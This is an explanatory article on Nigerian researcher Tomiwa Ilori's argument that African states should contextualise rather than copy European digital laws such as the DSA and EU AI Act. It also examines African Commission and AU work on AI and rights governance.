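# Tomiwa Ilori on Africa's Place in Global AI Governance

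## Who is Tomiwa Ilori, and what has he said about AI governance?

Tomiwa Ilori is a Nigerian lawyer and human rights researcher who studies the rules that governments and companies make for the internet in Africa. He argues that African countries should base their digital rules on their own problems and on the human rights standards that African institutions have already adopted, and should borrow foreign provisions only where these improve the local rules. He calls this contextualisation and states it most clearly in *Contextualisation over Replication* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries.

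African governments now face a similar choice over AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that guide how people build and use AI. They can write their own rules, copy others', or push for a larger role in writing shared ones. Ilori's work on platforms is relevant to all three options, but he has said very little about AI itself.

### Career and writings

Ilori earned his first law degree at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria and then worked for Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights organisation. There he gave legal support to the Digital Rights and Freedom bill, which CIPESA, an East African research group on internet policy, describes as the first digital rights legislation in Africa. So he came to the subject through work on a domestic bill, some years before he wrote about European law.

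Ilori earned his master's degree and doctorate at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, where he also held a postdoctoral post and coordinated work on expression and digital rights at the Centre for Human Rights. His doctorate was on freedom of expression, which has remained the main subject of his writing. HURIDOCS, which provides information tools to human rights groups, later hosted him as a fellow researching digital security for activists in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe. He also served as an expert consultant to the UN human rights office before becoming a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, according to his staff profile there, *Tomiwa Ilori*.

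Some of Ilori's views come from his experience as an internet user. In an interview with David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, he recalled living in Kampala when people there had to pay a tax to go online. He could afford the tax but still considers it censorship, because someone who must choose between paying it and buying bread will buy bread.

His publications have the same focus, and none of those described here is about AI. In December 2019 he analysed a Nigerian bill against internet falsehoods, and in May 2020 he wrote on internet access and women's rights; the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria lists both pieces. He also co-wrote an article for the news site TechCentral that drew on his research with colleagues into how internet shutdowns affect human rights and democratic development in sub-Saharan Africa. The journal article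 *Protecting digital rights through soft law* (2024) discusses how African states might come to implement a continental declaration on expression. Another, *A Postcolonial Legal Critique of Online Expression in Africa* (2024), traces present-day cybercrime offences back to colonial criminal codes.

### What he has said about AI

The only statement by Ilori specifically about AI found so far is a short passage in his interview with Greene, so his documented position concerns digital regulation more broadly. The interview is undated, but Ilori refers to the Nairobi protests of June 2024 as recent. At the time, he was advising the African arm of B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office.

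B-Tech applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, to technology companies. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by business, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and people harmed by a company should have access to a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility mainly through due diligence, which means looking for ways their products might harm people's rights, acting on what they find, and accounting for the results. Ilori said that B-Tech was studying how the principles apply to generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), what guidance they can offer regulators, and what policymakers should look for when regulating it.

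He was describing a programme of work and did not answer these questions. He took no position on any AI law and did not discuss Africa's part in AI negotiations.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project's first papers recommended that states and companies concentrate on harm to internationally agreed human rights. The papers also treated due diligence by the developers of the most advanced models as a basis for managing risk among the firms that build on those models. In October 2025, as Muhamad reports for CIPESA, B-Tech's African arm helped convene a session in Lusaka on voluntary disclosure by companies about their AI. By July 2026 B-Tech had a toolkit for bringing human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) presents it as a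 remedy for the tendency to discuss rights only after a system is in use and the harm has surfaced. All this is the UN office's work, and Ilori's advisory role does not make him its author. He had moved to Human Rights Watch by January 2026.

Ilori made other remarks in the interview with Greene that are relevant to AI, though they don't mention it by name. He wants platforms to label problematic content accurately, and said he did not mean with automated tools. He asked what goes on inside the "algorithm black box" that promotes some speech and buries the rest. He also said he always tells technology companies that if a country is good enough to earn money in, it is good enough to respect human rights in. That last demand applies directly to AI developers, since they are technology companies. His doubt about automated labelling is harder to extend to AI more broadly, because it concerns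 the accuracy of one tool for one job and he gave no evidence for it in the interview.

### The African institutions

His method depends on existing African standards, most of which come from a few institutions. The African Union (AU), the continental organisation of African states, has 55 members. It can adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and endorse non-binding strategies, such as its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AU AI Strategy). The AU endorsed this strategy at a session in Accra in July 2024, as the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY reported in *Developing Ethical and Inclusive AI Governance Strategies for Africa's Digital Future* (2024).

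The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is the continent's main human rights treaty, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an AU body, promotes and interprets it. Ilori describes a case in which the Commission's interpretation strengthened a right without any amendment to the treaty. Article 9 of the Charter gives every individual the right to express and disseminate opinions "within the law". Governments read those words as permission to limit speech by any statute they passed, which would have given the right almost no protection. The Commission ruled that "the law" here means international law, so a national statute that restricts speech must itself meet international standards.

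The Commission also produces soft law, such as declarations, guidelines and resolutions, which guides states but does not bind them as a treaty does. The most important for Ilori is the Commission's revised Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa (the 2019 Declaration), which extends Article 9 to the internet. Ilori calls it "near-binding" because it rests on powers that the Charter gives the Commission and requires states to report how they have complied. Reporting does not guarantee compliance, and Mbanje and Okoloise (2024) note in *A contextual approach to strengthening state capacity* that states that have ratified the Charter still have significant difficulty implementing the Commission's recommendations.

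The Commission resolved in February 2021 to have AI studied, according to *ACHPR study charts path for ethical AI in Africa* (2025), a statement by the southern African media freedom group MISA. It published the result as its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025). Because in 2022 Ilori wanted the Commission to lead on platform rules, it is reasonable to ask whether his proposal also applies to AI, though no source has been found in which he argues that it does.

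### Where international AI rules are made

No single body writes the world's AI rules. Speakers at a June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), named the principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the EU AI Act and various national strategies. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta told the panel there was no lack of frameworks.

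The UN has the widest membership. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, calls a landmark. It has since added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss common approaches, and a scientific panel to supply evidence. Neither can make binding law. Governments have also met at AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These summits usually produce declarations, and the host strongly influences the agenda and the guest list.

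Technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization attract less attention. Their committees, staffed largely by experts from companies and national standards institutes, decide how to test a system or document its risks. Their standards are formally voluntary but gain force when a law relies on them. The EU AI Act, for example, lets companies show compliance by following approved European standards.

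Most binding rules on AI have come from regional bodies. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It can reach beyond Europe through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies apply one standard everywhere (de facto) or other legislatures copy the text (de jure). The Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and separate from it, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The African Commission's draft study suggested an African convention that would draw on lessons from that treaty. The Digital Rights Alliance Africa (DRAA) criticised this suggestion, saying the study's own findings did not support it.

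These levels depend on one another. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief from a US think tank, argues that global governance of AI is necessary for Africa but not sufficient, and needs support from the AU AI Strategy, national commitments and strong state institutions. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks the Global Dialogue to prefer high-level principles and flexible frameworks to detailed rules, so that African nations can design governance to suit their social and economic conditions. The Global Center's position is close to what Ilori recommends for platforms, but its submission also calls for firm red lines, ideally in a global convention.

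### African states and African publics

People who say Africa has no voice in technology rules may mean that African governments lack influence where others write the rules, or that African people lack influence over the rules they live under, whoever negotiates them. Either problem can exist without the other, and they need different remedies.

Most calls for African participation in AI governance are about governments. Edetaen Ojo, who heads the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda, wants the continent to speak "with a coordinated voice" in AI negotiations, as Adewale reports in *Africa Must Strive to Shape Global AI Agenda, Says MRA's Executive Director*. In a submission to the UN on military AI, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights says the AU's Peace and Security Council has also stressed the need for African perspectives in global AI frameworks. Ojo does ask that the common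 position rest on human rights and democratic values. But in practice, ministries and diplomats speak for the continent in negotiations, and citizens shape the position only as far as their governments let them.

In his postcolonial critique, Ilori writes that most countries of the Global South, and African ones especially, have no meaningful input into the content policies of the large platforms. Yet he concludes in the same article that states "cannot be entrusted with sole responsibility" for governing online speech. His reason is that colonial administrations introduced offences such as sedition, criminal defamation and the publication of false news, and independent governments kept many of them and then wrote them into new laws on cybercrime and electronic communications. Ghana's 1960 criminal code, for instance, punished false information, and so does section 76 of its Electronic Communications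 Act of 2008. When a government asks a platform to remove a post, the company tends to defer to "local law", so an offence designed to protect a colonial government from its subjects ends up restricting what people can read online.

Ilori calls this a form of digital colonialism, which he distinguishes from the phrase's more common meaning, the extraction of data by foreign companies. The legal lineage is persuasive for Kenya, Nigeria and other former British territories, but it fits Ethiopia less well. Ethiopia has criminal defamation and insult offences although, as Ilori says, it was never colonised, so he has to class it as "semi-linear", meaning influenced by colonial models without receiving them directly. A simpler explanation is that governments of many kinds find such offences useful. Ilori partly accepts this when he writes that colonialism alone cannot take the blame. This strengthens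 his case against trusting states, because present governments are responsible for keeping laws they could have repealed decades ago.

The interests of a state and its public can differ widely, as they did in Uganda. On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, the country's telecommunications regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access nationwide, citing misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. The day before, the government had told at least ten non-governmental organisations to stop work indefinitely. Ilori, speaking for his employer, Human Rights Watch, in *Uganda* (2026), called for immediate restoration and asked the AU and the East African Community to press the authorities to comply with human rights standards. The case does not involve AI, but the same government represents Ugandans at the AU and the UN, and giving it more weight in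 an AI negotiation would not by itself help the people it had silenced.

Ilori's reforms need governments to act, since only a legislature can repeal a sedition law. His appeal over Uganda also depends on them, because the AU is an organisation of governments, several of which have shut down the internet themselves. He proposes that states share the work with the UN and AU human rights systems, civil society and national human rights institutions. On misinformation, he told Greene that governments should "step back" but stay involved, bringing the other parties together instead of passing more criminal laws.

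That arrangement can also leave some people unrepresented. Digital rights organisations can speak where a government will not, and some already comment on African AI policy, but nobody elects them, and a farmer or a content moderator may have no more influence over them than over a ministry. Ilori's insistence on many participants guards against a state that claims to speak for everyone, but it does not settle who speaks for people whom neither the state nor an organised group represents.

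## Why does Ilori warn African states against copying European digital law?

Ilori warns African states against copying European digital law mainly because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) works alongside European courts, regulators and criminal codes, and a country that copies its text gets none of these. He made the argument in Verfassungsblog in November 2022, a few weeks after the EU adopted the DSA.

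Ilori starts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations handle personal data, because it had already reached Africa. The Brussels effect spread it there both de facto, through companies' worldwide practice, and de jure, through legislation. As evidence of the latter, Ilori points to similarities in the data protection rules of Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. He attributes both effects mainly to economic and trade interests. Arias González, Rodríguez and Mishra write in *Collective Data Protection* that more than 20 African countries have since passed or begun drafting laws close to the GDPR, and that very few people have criticised the practice.

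Ilori recommends "cautious optimism" about the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). He calls the EU "notorious" for using its laws to dominate global digital standards, but says there was no evidence yet that the DSA was having that effect. The DSA settles questions that have long been unresolved in African countries: when a platform is liable for what its users post, what each type of service must do, and who supervises it. Platforms might extend their European practices to Africa, and African legislators might turn the same principles into law, which would make them harder for platforms to ignore.

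The first of these hopes has a weak legal basis. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, but Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, covers only risks "in the Union". A platform can therefore fully meet that duty without assessing risks in Africa. European practice can also displace African law. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from the European development policy think tank ECDPM, describes European companies in Africa that prioritise GDPR compliance over domestic data protection laws.

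### Three problems with a transplant

Article 16 of the DSA, "Notice and action mechanisms", requires any service that hosts users' content to let people report material they consider illegal. Each report should include a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of the reasons, but Ilori objects that it is unclear what counts as sufficient. His more serious objection concerns the word "illegal", which the DSA relies on other laws to define. In many African countries, those laws include loosely worded offences such as insult, false information and criminal defamation. Copying Article 16 would create a new way to enforce these laws, and Ilori notes that platforms already remove too much content.

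Article 40 lets national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand data from the largest platforms. Ilori says that no judge checks whether a demand is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Later in the essay he makes the narrower claim that judicial oversight in advance is limited. That claim is easier to defend, because companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts afterwards. A later challenge offers much less protection in countries where courts seldom rule against the government, so the same article would be more dangerous there than in the EU.

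The last problem is the cost of enforcement. Ilori gives $26 million as the initial cost of hiring outside staff to enforce the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's companion law on competition, before any spending by national regulators. He thinks such sums might put African governments off, but suggests a supervisory fee as a partial answer. Article 43 of the DSA lets the Commission charge the largest platforms such a fee, and African countries could do the same. Ilori says the fee cannot exceed 0.05% of annual turnover, but the adopted article caps it at 0.05% of worldwide net income, a smaller base that yields nothing from a company without profits. Even at 0.05% of turnover, raising $26 million would require platforms with $52 billion in turnover. An African state could collect that much only if it counted the platforms' worldwide turnover and could make them pay.

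Copying the numbers in European law can also cause problems, although Ilori does not use this example. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that Article 33 ties to 10% of the EU's population. Most African countries have fewer than 45 million people, so a law that copied the number would exempt every platform from these duties, a problem they could avoid by copying the 10% rule instead.

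These problems are worse when the government itself causes harm. Ilori calls African governments "one of the biggest purveyors of online harms in the region" and names Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Eritrea. Asking them to regulate those harms, he writes, is like having cattle make the rules on hay. He gives no figures to show that governments are among the biggest purveyors, but his argument requires only that some governments behave this way. Such a government could use Article 40 to find its critics and Article 16 to take down what they write.

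### A hypothetical notice, from complaint to removal

Suppose a country copies Article 16 and keeps an old offence of publishing "false information likely to cause alarm". A nurse posts that the district hospital has run out of cholera treatment. A health ministry official files a notice about the post through the platform's online form, citing the offence and attaching a ministry statement that supplies are adequate.

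The platform's reviewer cannot inspect the hospital's storeroom, and the explanation looks well substantiated because it cites a real law and an official document. If the platform keeps the post and a court later finds it illegal, the company may be liable for having known about it and done nothing. It loses almost nothing by removing the post, so it does. The nurse can appeal if the country also copied the DSA's complaint procedures, but the appeal would be decided on the same offence and the same ministry statement. No judge has considered before the removal whether the post was false or whether the offence is compatible with human rights.

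The DSA contains a safeguard that Ilori's essay leaves out. Under Article 16(3), a notice counts as giving the platform knowledge only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The platform could argue that the nurse's case needs such an examination and refuse to act on the notice. This weakens Ilori's objection to the original article, but in the copy the safeguard helps only if the legislature keeps it and the company is willing to test it in the local courts.

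Nigeria had already moved in this direction when Ilori wrote. Its code of practice for online platforms took effect in September 2022. According to Bhatti's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), the code requires platforms to remove unlawful material within 48 hours and to disclose the identity of content creators when the regulator asks. That deadline leaves little time for legal examination. A London School of Economics (LSE) blog views the code more favourably, as a move away from fining and imprisoning users and towards placing duties on platforms. That would be an improvement for users, provided the government also repeals the offences it used against them. Ilori asks for that repeal and proposes the 2019 Declaration, which also calls for it, as a better starting point than the DSA.

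### Would the same problems follow the EU AI Act?

This comparison with the EU AI Act applies Ilori's reasoning but is not his own claim. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products.

Much of the Act does not apply yet, so a country that copies its high-risk rules today is copying rules that no European regulator has enforced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed those rules. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The earlier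 bans and the duties on general-purpose models remain in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The amendment also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

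Copying the AI Act would not recreate the Article 16 problem in the same form, because the Act regulates systems and has no equivalent of a takedown notice for a single post. But countries could still introduce vague offences through the list of bans. The new bans target systems based on the material they produce, and the EU defined one kind of material precisely, as realistic intimate depictions of identifiable people without their consent. A legislature that added "false information" to the list could punish a developer whose chatbot contradicted the government.

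Ilori's worry about data access applies most directly to the AI Act. The amending regulation describes the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, to request information, inspect premises and impose fines. It also binds the office to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and to procedural safeguards. An African state that copies the law can reproduce the powers in a few lines, but it does not get the charter or the courts that apply it.

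Ethiopia's draft AI law shows how copying EU law could go wrong. Yilma and Wodajo (2025) report in *Strategy as Governance* that the draft follows the EU's risk-based approach and adds criminal sanctions. It also defines the regulatory powers of the state's AI institute, which already develops and sells AI products, drafts AI policy and helps the police with crimes involving AI. The EU text was not written for a regulator with these other roles. Under a copied law, the institute could demand information from its own competitors while also working with the police.

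Cost would also be a problem again, and the EU's own experience is the best evidence of this. According to the amending regulation, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess AI systems were late. The regulation also directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff. Wealthy states with long experience of product regulation fell behind, so a government that cannot fund its data protection office is unlikely to do better with the same rules.

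The AI Act also depends on the DSA. Under the amending regulation, assessing AI built into a very large platform or search engine starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires. A country that copied only the AI Act would lack the law requiring those assessments and audits.

### The case against the European model for AI

Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Kenya make the same argument about AI that Ilori made about platforms. In a June 2026 article, reprinted as Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), they agree that Africa needs AI legislation but object that the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills adopt the EU's risk-based approach. That approach assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They don't consider it wrong in itself, but argue that it transfers badly to countries without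 these conditions. They want legislators to ask first what AI is already doing in their own countries: who controls the data, who benefits when governments use AI in policing or welfare, and who is harmed when a system makes a mistake.

Their other concern is that African states keep adding digital laws while leaving earlier ones unenforced. Their example is data protection, for which Bhatti supplies figures. Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76% in its plan for 2022 to 2025. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers in 2022 and no fines. These figures are strong evidence that the laws lack enforcement, but weaker evidence against copying, because an underfunded regulator would struggle just as much to enforce a locally written law. Local drafting helps with this problem only if it produces duties that the regulator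 has the resources to enforce.

Yilma and Mutung'u also suggest that governments seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until they have better rules. A moratorium is simpler to write than a risk-based law, but somebody still has to enforce it. It could also stop useful work. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, according to Yilma and Mutung'u, who do not weigh what patients would lose if that stopped.

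### Colonial hierarchy and the cost to innovation

Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, make a much stronger charge than Ilori does. They write within Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), whose scholars hold that international law appears neutral but sustains global hierarchies. Mudeyi and Effoduh argue that AI governance continues a colonial order in which rich countries make the rules and take the data, while poorer countries supply cheap labour, such as that of Kenyan content moderators who review disturbing material for foreign companies. They liken the EU AI Act's adoption in Africa to the imposition of colonial legal codes, and say that African states are "forced" to adopt norms they had little part in writing.

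The comparison fits the imbalance in who writes the rules, but "forced" goes too far. Bhatti reports that South Africa, which has a GDPR-style data law, has so far relied on existing and sector-specific rules rather than ones modelled on the AI Act, an option colonial subjects did not have. Mudeyi and Effoduh also propose a different remedy from Ilori's. They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data from its own people, and they welcome Nigerian rules that keep certain data inside the country. They acknowledge that AI surveillance can serve domestic elites as well as foreign powers. But data stored at home is easier for the home government to seize, so Ilori's distrust of governments applies to local storage as much as to Article 40.

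Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, also speaks of imperialism but is mainly concerned with growth. She argues that European rules raise costs, restrict the use of data and favour large Western companies that can afford to comply. One study she cites found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American firms. Her evidence about Africa is weaker. She links a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output to tighter restrictions on data, but the figure covers 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR applied only from May 2018.

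Bhatti and Ilori both fear that copying the DSA would help governments censor, and both prefer rules built around local needs, but they would probably write very different rules. Bhatti sees large platforms as drivers of development and wants flexible rules that leave companies room to experiment. Ilori wants platforms to answer for how they treat African users, and he praises the DSA for the transparency and accountability duties that Bhatti considers burdens.

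### What borrowing can save

There is still a good case for copying. Drafting a technology law from scratch takes specialist lawyers and years of consultation, and many ministries are short of both lawyers and time. A European law comes with official guidance, published commentary and, eventually, court rulings that a small regulator could not produce alone. Companies already know the rules, so they may comply sooner and complain less.

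Trade is the other attraction. Under the GDPR, the Commission can recognise a country's data protection as adequate, which lets personal data flow there freely from the EU. Bhatti cites a study in which countries with this status saw digital trade rise by up to 14%. But passing a similar law does not guarantee the status. Kenya and South Africa had both passed GDPR-style laws, yet as of January 2026 no country in sub-Saharan Africa had it. The AI Act has no equivalent recognition. It applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Kenyan developer selling in Europe must therefore comply whatever Kenyan law requires. A matching law at home would spare that developer a second set of rules, but it would also apply those rules to Kenyan firms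 that never sell to Europe.

This defence of borrowing works against someone who would refuse all European law, but not against Ilori, who would adopt the supervisory fee and any other provision that improves a local rule. Wholesale copying also saves less drafting than it seems to, because the original keeps changing. Within two years of the AI Act's entry into force, the EU had redefined which components count as safety-related, softened the duty to train staff in AI and added new bans. A country that had copied the 2024 text would already need lawyers to decide which of these changes to copy.

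## Which African institutions could write the rules, and would states follow them?

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Ilori proposes that the African Commission take the lead by developing a regional document on how African states should regulate harmful online content while respecting human rights. Governments would base their own laws on this document, and it could eventually support a regional law comparable to the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission cannot pass such a law, because only AU member states can adopt a treaty. But Article 45 of the African Charter lets it "formulate and lay down" principles for solving human rights problems. It used that power to adopt the 2019 Declaration, which Ilori describes as the closest thing the region has to a constitution on digital rights.

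### What the 2019 Declaration requires

Ilori relies mainly on two of the Declaration's 43 principles. Under one of them, Principle 22, states should bring their criminal restrictions on speech into line with international standards. Ilori takes this to mean repealing the vague speech offences that copying the DSA would help governments enforce.

Principle 39(4) bars governments from requiring the removal of online content unless the demand meets five safeguards. One is that an independent and impartial judicial authority must impose it. Law enforcement agencies can request removal without a judge's order only to prevent imminent danger to life or property, and a court must review the request afterwards.

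These principles would have helped the nurse in the earlier example, whose post about missing cholera treatment disappeared after a ministry official filled in a form. The official would have had to persuade a judge, and would have had no false-information offence to cite. But the ministry could still have claimed that the post endangered lives by causing panic, and used the emergency route. Because Principle 39(4) restricts only demands by states, a private supporter of the government could also have sent the notice instead.

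The Declaration already covers some uses of AI. Principle 39 requires states to ensure that internet intermediaries develop and use AI and algorithms in ways compatible with human rights law. This covers a platform's automated moderation and recommendations, but not a bank's credit-scoring model. Principles 40 and 41, on privacy, personal data and surveillance, apply more widely. The Commission would need further rules for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a welfare payment or medical care.

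### Ilori's defence of soft law

In *Protecting digital rights through soft law*, Ilori begins with the abuses that made the Declaration necessary. More than 30 African countries have shut down internet access since Guinea did so in 2007, and more than 16 have blocked social media platforms. Standards against such conduct were scattered across UN and AU documents, and governments could argue that international rules were too remote from local conditions. The Declaration put the standards in a single African text. It also filled a gap in the African Charter, which has no explicit right to privacy.

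Ilori argues that soft law suits the subject because it can adapt as technology changes. He also answers the usual objections to it. One is that unaccountable people write it, to which he responds by citing the Commission's revision of the Declaration, which began in 2016 and involved a drafting team of 15. In 2019 the Commission consulted the public, invited every state party to the Charter to comment, and held workshops on the draft in Mozambique, Namibia and The Gambia before adopting it that November. This is a good answer, although inviting governments to comment does not show that they agreed.

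His answer on weak enforcement is less convincing. He points out that Principle 43 tells states to take legislative, judicial, administrative and other measures, but these are ways to comply, and the principle sets no penalty for refusing. Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021, about a year and a half after the Commission adopted the Declaration, and kept it blocked until January 2022. Ilori says that no law backed the ban.

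Ilori's main evidence that soft law works is the Commission's Model Law on Access to Information for Africa, a template statute that grew out of the Declaration's 2002 predecessor. He writes that four African countries had dedicated access-to-information laws when the Commission adopted the template in 2013. By 2022 more than half did, after a campaign that began with six pilot countries. Four looks too low, since Angola, South Africa, Uganda, Liberia and Nigeria had all passed such laws by 2011. Ilori also accepts that other factors contributed to the increase. Governments may find access laws easier to accept than the Declaration, because they can pass one and then ignore the requests they receive, while repealing a sedition law means giving up a power they use.

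Ilori wants the Commission to write a similar implementation plan for the Declaration, perhaps starting with pilot countries. More specific instruments would follow, such as model laws on surveillance, personal data and online speech. He also recommends training the judges who approve surveillance requests, and asks the Commission to publish its drafting records and translate the Declaration into Swahili and other African languages.

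Each country's national human rights institution, a public body that monitors rights, would have a desk to oversee the work and help the government report to the Commission. Ilori suggests that these institutions also seek money from philanthropies and companies, under ethical rules. Taking company money would be awkward for an office that may have to criticise platforms.

Ilori mentions AI once in the article, when he lists national AI plans among the further measures states could take to carry out the Declaration. He does not develop the idea.

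### The Commission's work on AI

The Commission had addressed AI before Ilori published either piece. In Resolution 473, its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), it called on states to keep AI compatible with the African Charter, work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework, and make sure people can understand AI decisions that affect them. It also asked the AU to urgently develop a regional regulatory framework, and said meaningful human control over AI should become a human rights principle.

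One clause comes close to contextualisation by urging states to adjust imported AI to African needs and to seriously consider African values when they write rules. The first half is about imported technology, however, while Ilori's argument is about imported law.

The resolution also committed the Commission to a study, which Commissioners Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led with technical support from the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria. Thompson Chengeta was the consultant, and Dersso (2025) acknowledges his help in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*. No source found so far shows that Ilori took part in the study, although he had worked at the centre. The Commission released a draft in April 2025 and took comments until 8 May.

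The draft goes through the Charter right by right, from dignity and fair trial to work and health, and then turns to the rights of peoples, such as development and economic self-determination. An African standard could differ most from a European one on these peoples' rights. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights uses the term "data colonialism" for foreign companies taking Africans' data, often without proper consent. Dersso's submission on military AI applies similar reasoning to minerals. The technology depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which Africa has in abundance, and Article 21 of the Charter obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation. Dersso concludes that rules on military AI should also cover how companies extract these minerals.

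The draft's most ambitious recommendation is an African framework convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that would set general duties and leave the detail to later agreements and national law. In their *Comments and Input*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa argue that the draft's findings do not support this recommendation. They object that the draft never assesses the Council of Europe treaty it recommends learning from. The draft also calls existing African laws insufficient without examining whether governments could amend them or enforce them better, and it does not explain how the Commission, which cannot adopt a treaty, could bring one about.

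Ilori's case against copying the DSA supports the first of these criticisms. The critics themselves want a pan-African framework on data protection and AI, and they have not shown that a convention would be a mistake. They also ask for African evidence, such as attempts to use AI in elections and in the policing of assemblies in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. They think the draft has too little on privacy, and the Commission could partly fix this by drawing on Principles 40 and 41 of its own Declaration.

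By the end of July 2026, the Commission had not reported adopting the study. None of its communiqués from the *Final communiqué of the 84th Ordinary Session* (2025) to that of the 88th session (2026) list the study among the adopted documents. The Commission met again in Dakar until 21 October, according to APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026), so it may have adopted the study since. At that meeting, Senegal called for human rights protection to adapt to AI, as Ndongo (2026) reports in *Droits humains*.

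The Commission has moved slowly on AI, even by its own standards. It revised the Declaration in less than three and a half years, but more than five years after Resolution 473 it had only a draft study on AI. Its work on platforms is further along, and in July 2026 it reviewed draft guidelines on information integrity and the responsibilities of technology companies operating in Africa. Judging by their title, these guidelines are close to the document Ilori called for in 2022.

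### The AU AI Strategy

The AU's political bodies finished their AI document sooner, but the document they endorsed, the AU AI Strategy, is a non-binding plan. The strategy asks member states to write national AI strategies in line with it, and says they need to pass or amend laws on subjects such as data protection, intellectual property and cybersecurity. It also proposes a regional ethics board, an advisory board and ethics guidelines. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers, only "requested" that members support the strategy's implementation.

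Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the strategy is a governance instrument. The idea dates from 2019, but they say the text was mostly written between April and July 2024, when the AU wanted a common position for UN negotiations. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU's secretariat, described the strategy as an advocacy instrument for those talks. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that guiding African regulation was at most a secondary aim.

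A strategy can still be a first step towards law. The EU hinted at legislation in its 2018 AI strategy and passed the AI Act six years later. By 2025 close to a dozen African countries had national strategies or policies, but Yilma and Wodajo found proposed AI laws only in Morocco and Ethiopia. They also found no clear path in the AU's document towards a continental treaty or soft law. African governments readily sign statements on AI. Almost every AU member signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The declaration endorses an African scientific panel, which would advise but could not regulate.

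The strategy also gives little help to a government that wants to follow Ilori's method. It names the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples of best practice in regulation. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its act and that Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. They expect the lack of a clear African model to push governments towards European ones, as happened with data protection and cybercrime.

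### Would states comply?

Leah Junck, head of research at the Global Center on AI Governance, argues in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* (2026) that African standards often fail at the national level. Junck writes that soft laws "establish ideals but fail to track action or enforce penalties". AU efforts often stall because countries do too little at home and the organisations involved lack resources, training and mandates. Junck cites a 2024 index in which 30 of the 40 countries assessed lacked robust AI safeguards.

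Principle 43(4) of the Declaration requires states to describe their compliance in the reports they must send the Commission every two years under Article 62 of the Charter. Few send these reports on time. In May 2026, only seven of the 54 states were up to date, according to the Commission's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026). Another 18 had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one. Tunisia had recently covered 2006 to 2024 in a single report, according to the *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026).

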